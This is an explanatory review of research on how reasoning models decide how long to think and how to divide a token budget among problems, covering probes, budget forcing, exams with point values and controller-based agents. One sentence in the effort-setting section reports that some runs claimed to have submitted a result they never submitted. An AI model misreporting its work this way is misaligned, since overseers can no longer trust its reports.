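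The probes worked well on mathematics. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one 84 percent of the time. Its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by an average of 3 percentage points. The probe could often predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe for early exit, which means ending a chain before the model would have ended it. Without early exit, the model was right 88.6 percent of the time. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated at 0.90 or higher gave the same accuracy with 19 percent fewer tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 saved 24 percent of tokens and reduced accuracy to 88.2 percent. With a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4 percent, compared with about 82.5 percent when every chain was stopped after a fixed number of answers,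 at a similar token count.

This probe estimates the chance that the model's current answer is right, but not whether more thinking would improve it. Early exit still works at high thresholds because little room for improvement remains. If the chance is already 0.90, more thinking can raise it by at most 0.10.

A low commitment is much less informative. Zhou and colleagues interrupted reasoning chains that had the right answer and inserted a sentence claiming to have found an error, along with a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue. A rule that gave up whenever confidence fell would have stopped these chains before they could recover.

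The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers needed the right answers to train the probe, and a probe that worked on one subject didn't always work on another. On logic questions, a probe trained on competition problems ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a probe trained on logic questions reached only 67 percent. On the harder AIME problems, the competition probe's confidence was off by an average of 28 points. The hidden states contain useful information about correctness, but nobody has shown that they contain a signal the model could use on any question.

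Reinforcement learning may also have done little to teach models to use the information, since an outcome reward without a length penalty barely discourages redundant checks. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate R1's chains, so it probably picked up R1's tendency to check too.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

A program can also override the model's decision about when to stop thinking without reading its hidden states. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled the length of its thinking with a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the thinking, the program ends it at a set number of tokens and makes the model answer. To lengthen it, the program appends the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop. Lengthening raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent,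 or about two more of the contest's 30 problems.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, and possibly all, of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to the harm done by cutting chains of thought short. Accuracy falls when a program stops a model before it has worked out the answer, so a graph that starts with very short chains will slope upwards even if the model's own stopping point was a good one. Adding "Wait" to prolong the thinking had an inconsistent effect, as the fourth addition raised the score and the fifth lowered it. A reliable improvement would have suggested that the model had been stopping too early.

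*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a stricter version of the method, in which the program keeps adding "Wait" until the thinking reaches an exact number of tokens. According to Guan and colleagues, that study also found lower accuracy at larger budgets in some settings.

Training can change how much a model benefits from extra thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning under a fixed token budget improved accuracy within that budget but reduced the benefit of larger budgets. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning made it use more tokens without restoring the benefit. A model may therefore stop at a good point for the budget it was trained under but have little ability to use a larger one. "Wait" also doesn't indicate which step to check or which other approach to try.

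### Giving up on hard problems

Sometimes a model has no good answer and little chance of finding one. If the commitment and the verdict are both close to zero, it should give up, since more thinking will only use more tokens. A model that thinks less about a very hard problem than about a moderately hard one may therefore be managing its effort well.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared pairs of similar models, with and without a long chain of thought, on puzzles of varying size, such as the Tower of Hanoi with more or fewer disks. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models at first thought longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point where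 their accuracy collapsed they began to think less, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes that conclusion. It argues that response length limits prevented models from writing out some solutions, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks requires 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, but the same simple procedure solves both. A test that asks for every move may therefore fail to distinguish a model that cannot reason from one that cannot write out a long answer.

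These objections weaken the claim about a fundamental limit. They also suggest a sensible reason for thinking less, since working through the moves is pointless if a full solution doesn't exist or won't fit in the response. But they don't show that the models stopped for this reason, and they don't explain failures on solvable puzzles with solutions short enough to fit. A better test would be to ask the models for a short program that generates the moves. If they still gave up early, and solved more puzzles when a separate program made them continue, that would show they had given up too soon.

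Comparisons with people suggest that models more often think for too long than stop too early. Han-yu Wang describes this research in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). In 2025, De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven kinds of reasoning task, models wrote longer chains of thought for problems that took people longer to solve. Critics replied that this correlation doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way. One group reported that raising the models' reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a regularity that still needs explaining.

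Wang pointed out that two agents can both spend more time on hard problems but differ in when they give up. He reanalysed the same data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones. People seem to have abandoned some puzzles quickly, while models often kept writing. The models' failed chains of thought also contained more hesitant phrases than the successful ones, even after Wang controlled for length.

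The contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Some people also persisted without success, as a quarter of people's failed attempts were long, typically with 79 changes to the grid. On a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the groups separately, although each model made only five to eight mistakes. The data also contained just one attempt per model at each problem, so the analysis compares different models on the same problem and can't show whether any one model thinks longer on the attempts it fails.

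Long failures can be rational. Suppose that raising a model's limit from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens increases its chance of solving a problem from 10 to 30 percent. If the model continues until it finds a solution or reaches the limit, every failure will use 20,000 tokens and most successes will use fewer. Failures will therefore be longer on average, even though the higher limit tripled the success rate. Whether that increase justifies the extra tokens depends on how valuable a solution is.

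Wang proposes to test whether persistence helps by randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. Persistence helps if accuracy rises with the budget, but the extra thinking is wasted if accuracy levels off while the chains keep getting longer. Even if persistence helps on average, a model could still make bad decisions at particular points, such as when a chain has started repeating itself. Researchers could look for these by stopping some copies of a chain there and letting others continue, as Zhou and colleagues did at points where the answer was right. Persistence would be irrational if the model could recognise the situation but kept going even though this raised the chance of a right answer by too little to justify the tokens.

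Zhou and colleagues have partly answered this question for small models on competition mathematics. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, chains that kept running gained accuracy on average. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain for the smallest model was 7.9 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuing that long helped.

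## Dividing effort among problems

An agent working on a single question has to decide whether to keep thinking or stop. If it has several questions and a limited number of tokens, it must also decide whether more thinking would help more on another question. Suppose it has enough tokens left for one more block of thinking, which would raise its chance of success by 0.02 on an easy question, 0.40 on a medium-difficulty one and 0.01 on a very hard one. If the three questions are equally valuable, it should spend the block on the medium-difficulty one.

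If the easy question is worth thirty times as much as either of the others, its expected gain is 30 × 0.02 = 0.60, which is more than 0.40, so it comes first. The agent should therefore spend its next block of thinking on the question with the highest marginal value, which is the expected gain from that block. Difficulty is a poor guide to marginal value because another block adds little to a question that is nearly solved or hopeless. The gains change as the agent works, so it has to keep comparing them.

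### Allocation by an outside program

In August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They used a program outside the model to decide how to use computation on each question. A version of Google's PaLM 2 answered competition mathematics problems 2,048 times each, and the program sorted the problems into five groups by how often the answers were right. Another version of the program sorted them without knowing the correct answers, using scores from a second network that graded the attempts.

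For each group of problems, the program chose the most effective way to use a given number of attempts. The model did best on easy problems by revising one answer repeatedly, and on harder problems by mixing revisions with fresh starts. Choosing this way took about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the same accuracy by picking the best of many independent answers. On problems the model could sometimes solve, extra test-time compute could also help more than switching to a model about 14 times as large, but almost nothing helped on the hardest group.

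The fourfold saving doesn't count the 2,048 answers the program needed to estimate difficulty. The program also gave every question the same number of attempts and chose only how to use them, so it didn't move effort from one question to another.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, do move it. They write φᵢ(t) for the usefulness of spending t tokens on question i, and look for the division of a fixed budget that makes the total as large as possible. At the best division, every question that gets any tokens satisfies

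φᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ,

where φᵢ′ is the gain from the next token and λ, the shadow price, is what one more token of budget would add to the total. If the next token gained more on one question than on another, moving a token between them would raise the total.

The condition isn't enough by itself. In their model, tokens are useless until the chain is long enough to reach a solution, just as learning one of the two hidden bits gained nothing. After that, the tokens' usefulness rises steeply and then tails off. The program therefore also checks that the usefulness of a question's whole allocation exceeds λ per token, φᵢ(tᵢ) > λtᵢ, and otherwise gives the question no tokens.

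Suppose four questions need 200, 400, 900 and 3,000 tokens to solve, and the total budget is 1,024. An equal split gives each question 256 tokens, which is enough for only the first. Abandoning the last two leaves enough to solve the first two.

Wan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a small model and used a separate network to predict the length of each solution. With an average of 256 tokens per question on a balanced mixture of problems, their method solved 14.6 percent and an equal split solved 3.0 percent. Giving each question tokens in proportion to its predicted length solved only 0.6 percent, which is direct evidence against giving harder problems more tokens when tokens are scarce. With 2,048 tokens per question, the advantage of their method nearly disappeared, as it solved 22.8 percent and the equal split solved 21.6 percent.

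The method treats every question as equally valuable, so it would abandon a long question even if it were the only one the user cared about. It also needs someone to train the predictor. A model that could manage its own thinking would make these judgements itself.

### An exam with one token budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning models divide effort among problems. They gave each model an exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, told it how many points each question was worth, and set a single token budget for the whole exam. The prompt told the model to maximize its total score. It could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to them later. Once it had finished thinking or used up its budget, the researchers asked for its answers in a separate request.

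The group built 50 exams of each length and varied the points and the order while keeping the questions the same. In one version every question was worth 10 points, and in another each had a random value from 1 to 15. A third version gave more points to the harder questions, and a fourth gave more to the easier ones. The seven models were two that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

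To measure effort, the researchers split each chain of thought wherever the model named a question and counted the tokens that followed. They calculated rank correlations between effort and features of the questions. A correlation of 1 means effort rises in step with the feature, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means effort falls as the feature rises. The correlations for position and difficulty each control for the other.

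| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions seriously attempted (open-weight models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens before the end. A question's point value had almost no effect on how much they thought about it or how early they started it. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues concluded that the models reacted to difficulty while working on a question and had not budgeted tokens for it in advance.

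The last row of the table compares the shared exam with a version in which the model solved each question separately, with an equal share of the budget. Harder questions carried more points in this comparison. On exams of 20 questions, all seven models scored lower when they divided the budget themselves. The open-weight models' average scores ranged from about 10 to 42 percent across conditions, so a loss of 5 points is substantial. Some of the loss may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt, which the separate version removed.

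The group also estimated which questions were worth the effort. They let each model solve every question alone with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the points it earned by the tokens it used, with wrong answers earning zero. On exams of 10 questions with random points, arranged from easy to hard, 59 percent of the questions the models seriously attempted were among the best in points per token, no better than random choice would have done. The models spent about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed with the large budget. No model could have known all this in advance, but one with some sense of its chances should have done better than random choice.

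When instructed to plan, the open-weight models seriously attempted 54 percent of the questions on the longest exams, up from 40 percent. But their effort depended even less on how many points each question was worth, so they had spread their thinking more evenly without directing it to the valuable questions. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hardest and least valuable questions came first than when the easiest and most valuable did. They could have avoided most of this loss by starting from the end of the exam.

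The prompt may be partly responsible, since it ended by telling the model to "think through each question carefully", which discourages skipping questions. The models also had no running count of the tokens they had used. That could explain why they ran out of tokens, but a model doesn't need a count to start with a question worth 15 points instead of one worth 2.

In a smaller experiment on predicting the output of short programs, the models followed the order of the questions almost exactly and again ignored the points. Fan and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and five of their seven models were small ones from 2025. Their results are strong evidence about the models they tested but weaker evidence about the best models of 2026.

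### Larger models and visible budgets

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six main models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each contest had six equally valuable problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The researchers first measured how much a model used without a limit, then allowed it 20 or 80 percent of that amount. In one setting the model only wrote an answer. In the other it could run code and saw how much of its budget remained.

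The group compared each score with the score that the best division of the same budget would have earned, calculated from the model's own attempts at each problem separately. With tools and the looser budget, Opus 4.8 fell 3 to 11 percent short of this reference across subjects, and GPT-5.5 fell 10 to 17 percent short. Without tools, the largest shortfalls at the same budget were 39 and 43 percent. Seeing the remaining budget may have helped the models, but the tools also gave them feedback on their answers.

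The reference is hard to match because it uses hindsight. The researchers ran each problem five times at each budget level, so the calculation can favor levels where the model happened to be lucky. They also scored the equal split generously, counting a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share. A model with a 30 percent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 83 percent of the time. The paper reports that an equal split beat the models' own division at the looser budget without tools, for three of the six models according to its abstract and four according to its detailed results. This result is weaker evidence of bad allocation than the comparison in Fan and colleagues' exams.

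Results at the tightest budgets are also hard to interpret because there was little to allocate. An equal split gave GPT-5.5 without tools 38 tokens per mathematics problem and 6 per abstract-reasoning problem.

In the tool-using runs, Wang and colleagues examined problems that the reference division would have solved but the model missed. Under the tight budget, most models usually missed these problems because they had spent too much on others. Under the looser budget, four of the six models most often missed them by giving up after partial progress on a problem they could solve on its own. Some of these models therefore spent too long on one problem and too little on another within the same kind of contest.

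In some cases, the model recovered part of the loss when a simple rule made it look briefly at every problem before spending a second step on any. Under the tight budget, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of 6, but it lowered the score of Tencent's Hy-3 on abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48. Running a program soon shows whether more work is likely to help, whereas a brief look at an abstract puzzle may reveal very little.

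In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested planning separately from solving. They gave each of 20 models about 30 equally valuable problems and a budget of half the tokens it had needed for all of them. The model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens. The researchers then used the model's earlier attempts to calculate what its plan would have achieved. On their scale, 0 is the average result of a random order and 1 is the result of the best possible plan.

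The models averaged 0.10 when they could spend as many tokens as they needed on each problem until the budget ran out. When their planned token limits were enforced, the average fell to −0.60. The second figure exaggerates how bad the plans were, because the random order it is compared with had no such limits, and a problem earned nothing if its limit was even one token too low. Still, replacing the models' limits with an equal share for each chosen problem recovered 57 percent of the difference between the two averages, so the models' forecasts of how long they would think were evidently worse than an equal split.

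An agent can divide its effort badly because it doesn't know how much more thinking would help, or because it doesn't weigh that gain against the effort required. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models predicted labels and could accept a penalty to consider a richer set of possible rules. When the prompt stated the expected gain, the three models that reasoned at length weighed it against the penalty in roughly the right proportions. When the prompt didn't state the gain, the only model that finished its reasoning failed to estimate it. If larger models have the same weakness, telling them the points for each question solves only the easier part of the problem, because they must still estimate how much more thinking would help.

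### Who sets the budget in deployed systems

A commercial model usually gets one request at a time, and much of the control over its effort lies outside the model. Users and developers can choose an effort setting, which makes the model think more or less about whatever they ask. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) ran recent Claude models at settings from low to max. The default was medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar control, and its default output was the same length as its output at the medium setting.

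A router is a program that picks which model answers a request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used one to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model, based on features such as the request's complexity. A router has to decide before the reasoning starts. In Guan and colleagues' calculations, deciding beforehand whether to think offered much less room for improvement than deciding during reasoning when to stop.

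Developers can also leave the amount of thinking to the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, let developers either set a token budget for thinking or have the model choose the amount. The Claude 5.5 models use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think and the effort setting makes it think more or less.

An effort setting works somewhat like the shadow price. Raising the setting is like lowering the shadow price of tokens, and a model that allocated its effort perfectly would then think longer only where that was likely to help. The user's choice of setting also gives the model information it may lack about how much a right answer is worth.

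Weston and colleagues tested these settings on a laboratory problem. An agent had to find the thermal properties of a material by designing up to four heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. It reported three properties, each with a range it was 95 percent sure contained the true value. In 38 of the tasks for which they varied the effort, the simulator left out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, and the agent had to notice this and work around it.

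| Model | Effort setting | Ranges containing the true value | Median output tokens | Dollars per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default (medium) | 62% | 3,500 | 0.14 |
| | high | 76% | 5,100 | 0.28 |
| | extra high | 97% | 47,200 | 1.54 |
| | max | 93% | 75,700 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | default (high) | 56% | 2,700 | 0.07 |
| | max | 89% | 86,100 | 1.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | default (medium) | 49% | 7,400 | 0.01 |
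| | max | 90% | 95,800 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 94% | 3,300 | 1.04 |
| | max | 100% | 19,200 | 3.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | default | 99% | 20,800 | 1.56 |
| | max | 98% | 98,300 | 5.55 |

The Claude 5.5 models could do much better than they did by default. At high effort, a score that penalizes wide ranges improved, by a factor of 28 for Opus at extra high, so the gains didn't come simply from reporting wider ranges. Opus identified the missing physics in 35 percent of runs by default and 92 percent at extra high. Its adaptive thinking had therefore stopped well before more thinking ceased to help.

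Whether Opus stopped too early at the default setting depends on how much the measurement is worth. Moving from default to extra high added $1.40 per run and produced about one more correct range out of three. Moving from extra high to max nearly doubled the cost again without a detectable gain.

More thinking could even keep the model from submitting a result. At the max setting, 33 of Opus's 198 runs across all the tasks in the experiment reached a limit on total input and never submitted one, though in 16 of them the model wrote that it had. When the researchers doubled the limit for these 33 runs, 22 submitted a result, and the share of correct ranges rose to 99 percent.

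Extra tokens did little for several other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 39 to 45 percent when allowed to think at length, and two open-weight models didn't improve at all. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, nearly as many as Opus at max, but only 38 percent of its ranges contained the true value.

### Fewer tokens from newer models

The same experiment offers some evidence that newer models need fewer tokens for a given result. Sonnet 5.5 at its default setting wrote 2,700 tokens and got 56 percent of the ranges right, while Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on wrote 12,200 and got 45 percent. Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model in the study, did slightly better at its default setting than Opus 5.5 did at extra high, with less than half the tokens. But these results come from one kind of physics problem, and Sonnet 4.5 ran with a fixed thinking budget instead of adaptive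 thinking.

The model with the best results sometimes uses more tokens than a lower-ranked one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 482* that Claude Opus 5 came first in a test of how well models improve programs for Huawei's chips, but used more tokens than GPT-5.6, which came second.

A falling token count also doesn't show that a model divides its effort better. Suppose an older model spends 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 9,000 on a hard one. If its successor needs half as many tokens for every step, it will spend 500 and 4,500, which halves the total but leaves the division the same. Another successor might spend only 200 tokens on the easy question and still spend 9,000 on the hard one. That model allocates its effort better, but its total falls by only 8 percent.

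Wang and colleagues avoided much of this confusion by comparing each model's division of effort with the best one possible for that model. They found no sign that more capable models came closer to their best. Pairs of models with nearly equal scores on a general capability index differed as much in how far they fell short as pairs with very different scores. The comparison covers only a few models, most of them released within months of each other, so it can't rule out progress over several generations.

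Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested ten models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning generally made the models better at solving problems, but it didn't consistently improve their plans for dividing a budget among them. Researchers could test whether allocation has improved across generations by giving successive models from one developer the same exams, with points assigned to each problem. They would then measure how far each model's score falls below the best it could have achieved by dividing the same tokens differently.

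## Choosing what to think about

After an agent decides which problem to work on, it still has to choose what kind of thinking to do, and then build on the results. Russell expected it to need many kinds. AlphaGo did not have to make this choice because it had only one kind of computation.

The number game Countdown shows how much the kinds can differ. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose she must make 100 from 3, 6, 7 and 25, using each number once. Adding all four gives only 41, so she can rule out every solution that uses only addition and subtraction. She might try 25 × 3 = 75, find that she cannot make the missing 25 from 6 and 7, and backtrack. She could also work backwards. Since 100 is 25 × 4, she can set a subgoal of making 4 from the other three numbers, find 7 + 3 − 6, and then check the arithmetic. She could also call a tool, such as a short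 computer program that tries every combination, or delegate half of the combinations to a friend.

These steps produce different kinds of results. The sum of 41 rules out a class of attempts, the failure of 25 × 3 rules out one approach, and the subgoal replaces the problem with an easier one. The player has to remember each result and work out what it means for her next step.

### Where a model's kinds of thinking come from

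Researchers look for these kinds of thinking by labelling the steps in a model's chain of thought. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as verification only if it checks a result the model has already computed, and as backtracking only if the model abandons one line of reasoning for another. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds summarization, in which the model lists what it has finished and what remains. Of these labelled behaviours, summarization comes closest to Russell's requirement that an agent build on its results.

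*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) used Countdown to study how verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards affect learning. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen already tended to use these behaviours, and it improved far more than Llama. The researchers then trained Llama on text selected to contain the behaviours and applied reinforcement learning again, after which Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

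The researchers concluded that the behaviours helped cause the improvement. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they changed one model's behaviour and saw the effect, although the selected text may have differed from ordinary text in other ways. The result also fits the fact that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least sometimes.

Backtracking and verification mattered most in these experiments. That makes sense for Countdown, where most attempts fail and checking one takes a single line of arithmetic. The group left open which behaviours matter for programming or creative writing.

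### How models and people use them

A model can have a full set of reasoning skills and still use them at the wrong times. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from psychology research and looked for them in 192,212 chains of reasoning from 18 models. To compare models with people, they wrote 30 problems that require no expertise: ten story problems with clear goals, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. People solved some of these while thinking aloud, which produced 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen open-weight models solved each problem once.

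In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant blamed a mismatch in communication styles, then explained why slow replies hurt and considered what to do if the hurt continued. A small model, Olmo-3-7B, gave the same diagnosis, but it wrote 744 words to the participant's 285 and went through the evidence step by step, as an outside observer would.

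OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored every transcript on each element, from 0 if the element was absent to 2 if it was clearly present. The researchers adjusted the scores for length, since longer transcripts contain more of everything. The table shows the averages for some elements.

| Element | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | Models, right answers | Models, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
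| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Working backwards | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Managing goals | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

The models' reasoning included every element that people used, and the models scored higher on 25 of the 28. People who think aloud leave out steps they know well, which may explain part of this difference. People scored higher on awareness of their circumstances and of their own knowledge and abilities.

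When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning often became incoherent, and some participants said they were bad at this type of problem. When the models got a problem wrong, their reasoning was nearly as coherent as usual but contained much less checking, so a reader would find it harder to notice failed reasoning in a model's answer than in a person's.

More checking might not have corrected the wrong answers. Models check less on open-ended problems, which offer no calculation to repeat, so if they also failed more often on those problems, less checking would go with more wrong answers even if checking made no difference. From the story problems to the open-ended cases, the models' score for managing goals fell by 0.39, while people's rose by 0.09. People checked their reasoning about equally on all three types of problem. The researchers suggest that models learned to monitor themselves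 from training on answers that a program can check, and so monitor themselves mainly on similar problems.

The models also tended to start solving a problem before working out what it involved. In the large collection, 45 percent of the chains on diagnosis problems began by reasoning forward from the given facts, the most common opening. Success was most closely associated with chains that began by picking out the relevant details.

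To test whether a better order would help, the group turned the successful patterns into instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions told the model to identify the conflicting positions, think of possible resolutions and then trace the consequences of each. The five strongest models improved from 59.0 to 64.3 percent overall and gained 18.8 points on dilemmas, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points on average. The stronger models could evidently carry out a better plan than they would have chosen themselves.

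The gain on dilemmas may overstate the improvement in reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers that GPT-4.1 used to grade problems without a definite solution, so the instructions may have made the models' answers more like Sonnet's without making them better. The text models were all open-weight and from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may choose their approach more sensibly.

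### Thinking about the approach before starting

Oh and Gobet argue that a reasoning system needs a separate monitoring step before it generates anything. In their design, the system first retrieves stored knowledge about similar tasks, the strategies that suit them and its own past performance. It uses this knowledge to estimate how hard the task is and choose a strategy. After trying the strategy, it evaluates the outcome, updates its knowledge and begins another cycle if it hasn't reached the goal.

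The design follows two theories from psychology, Flavell's from 1979 and Nelson and Narens's from 1990. In the second, a person trying to remember something uses her feeling of knowing it to decide whether to keep searching. Oh and Gobet cite Luo and colleagues to show what current systems lose without such a step. Luo and colleagues found that models' performance falls by nearly 20 percent when they start with a poor approach, because they seldom recover from it.

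Oh and Gobet did not test their design. A reasoning model could do the same monitoring in the first paragraph of its chain of thought, but either way the benefit depends on how well the system can judge a task before starting it. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked models to forecast how many tokens they would need for each problem, and the forecasts were worse than splitting the tokens equally. A monitoring step that relied on such forecasts could easily pick the wrong strategy.

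Models may also fail to act on information they already have. In experiments on when a richer set of rules is worth adopting, Li, Chen and colleagues gave models a series of labels that mostly followed a simple rule. The few labels that didn't fit could be random errors, an exception worth remembering or the first sign of a different kind of rule.

The same observations can justify different choices here. Waiting for the next label before paying may be best if the possible explanations predict different labels, but it provides no new information if they all predict the same one. The models' predictions had already begun to shift in response to the labels that didn't fit. But when the models had only the observations to work from, they made the same decision every time, even when paying was the best choice.

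### An agent with a separate controller

These choices become more important when an agent works for hours. Such an agent is usually a language model run repeatedly inside a program called a harness, which runs the model's tools, stores its results and assembles the text for each call. A single piece of thinking may be an entire attempt at a proof, and the agent then has to decide whether to repair it, check it or try another approach. In many agents, the same model call does some of the work and decides what to do next, based on a growing record of the run.

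*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a Meta-Reasoning Agent that separates the two jobs. Model calls known as workers attempt the task, and a controller decides what they should do. The harness keeps every result in a memory that the controller can search. The controller repeats four stages.

1. Assess. The controller reads the new results, judges each one and rewrites a short account of the run. It might note that a proof's main argument looks sound but that nobody has verified one of the lemmas.

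2. Propose. It lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or trying a different proof. The researchers withhold the remaining budget at this stage so that the controller doesn't dismiss expensive ideas before considering them.

3. Evaluate. It weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one.

4. Dispatch. It writes instructions for one or more workers and chooses which earlier results each will see. A worker checking the lemma might receive the proof and any earlier criticism of it, while a worker making a fresh attempt might receive nothing but the problem. If the controller decides to stop, it submits one of the stored results.

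The budget limits the number of model calls. If the agent has b_t calls left at the start of cycle t, then

b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t − w_t,

where c_t is the number of calls the controller uses and w_t is the number the workers use. Deciding what to do therefore uses up the same budget as doing it. The Evaluate stage plays the role of Russell and Wefald's value of computation, but the model makes a judgement in words and does not calculate a number.

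The group compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a simpler agent that had the same model, workers and budget, but chose each action in a single call after reading the whole history of the run. They tested both on 30 proof problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, 507 long reasoning problems from LongCoT-mini, and the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a program and read its documentation, but can't see its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The budget was 100 calls for each reasoning problem and 1,200 for each program. The table gives the simpler agent's score first in each pair.

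| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did better on ProgramBench than the companies' own programming agents. OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0 with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 65.5 with Opus 4.8.

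Some of these differences are tiny. GPT-5.5's gain on the proofs is less than half the marks for one problem, and its gain on LongCoT-mini is about two problems out of 507. It is more persuasive that all twelve comparisons favour the design. If the design made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 4,096 times. They aren't fully independent, since the three models worked on the same problems, but the design probably helps on average.

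The two agents had equal budgets, but on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18 percent of its calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its budget. Some of the gain may therefore come from working longer. That would still be an improvement in control, because the simpler agent could have continued. But working longer doesn't always help much. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled the calls it used as its budget grew from 400 to 1,200, and its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3.

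The separate controller also hurts performance when calls are scarce. With a budget of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 on ProgramBench as a Meta-Reasoning Agent and 62.7 in the simpler design. The controller's better decisions make up for the calls it uses only in fairly long runs.

### Building on earlier results

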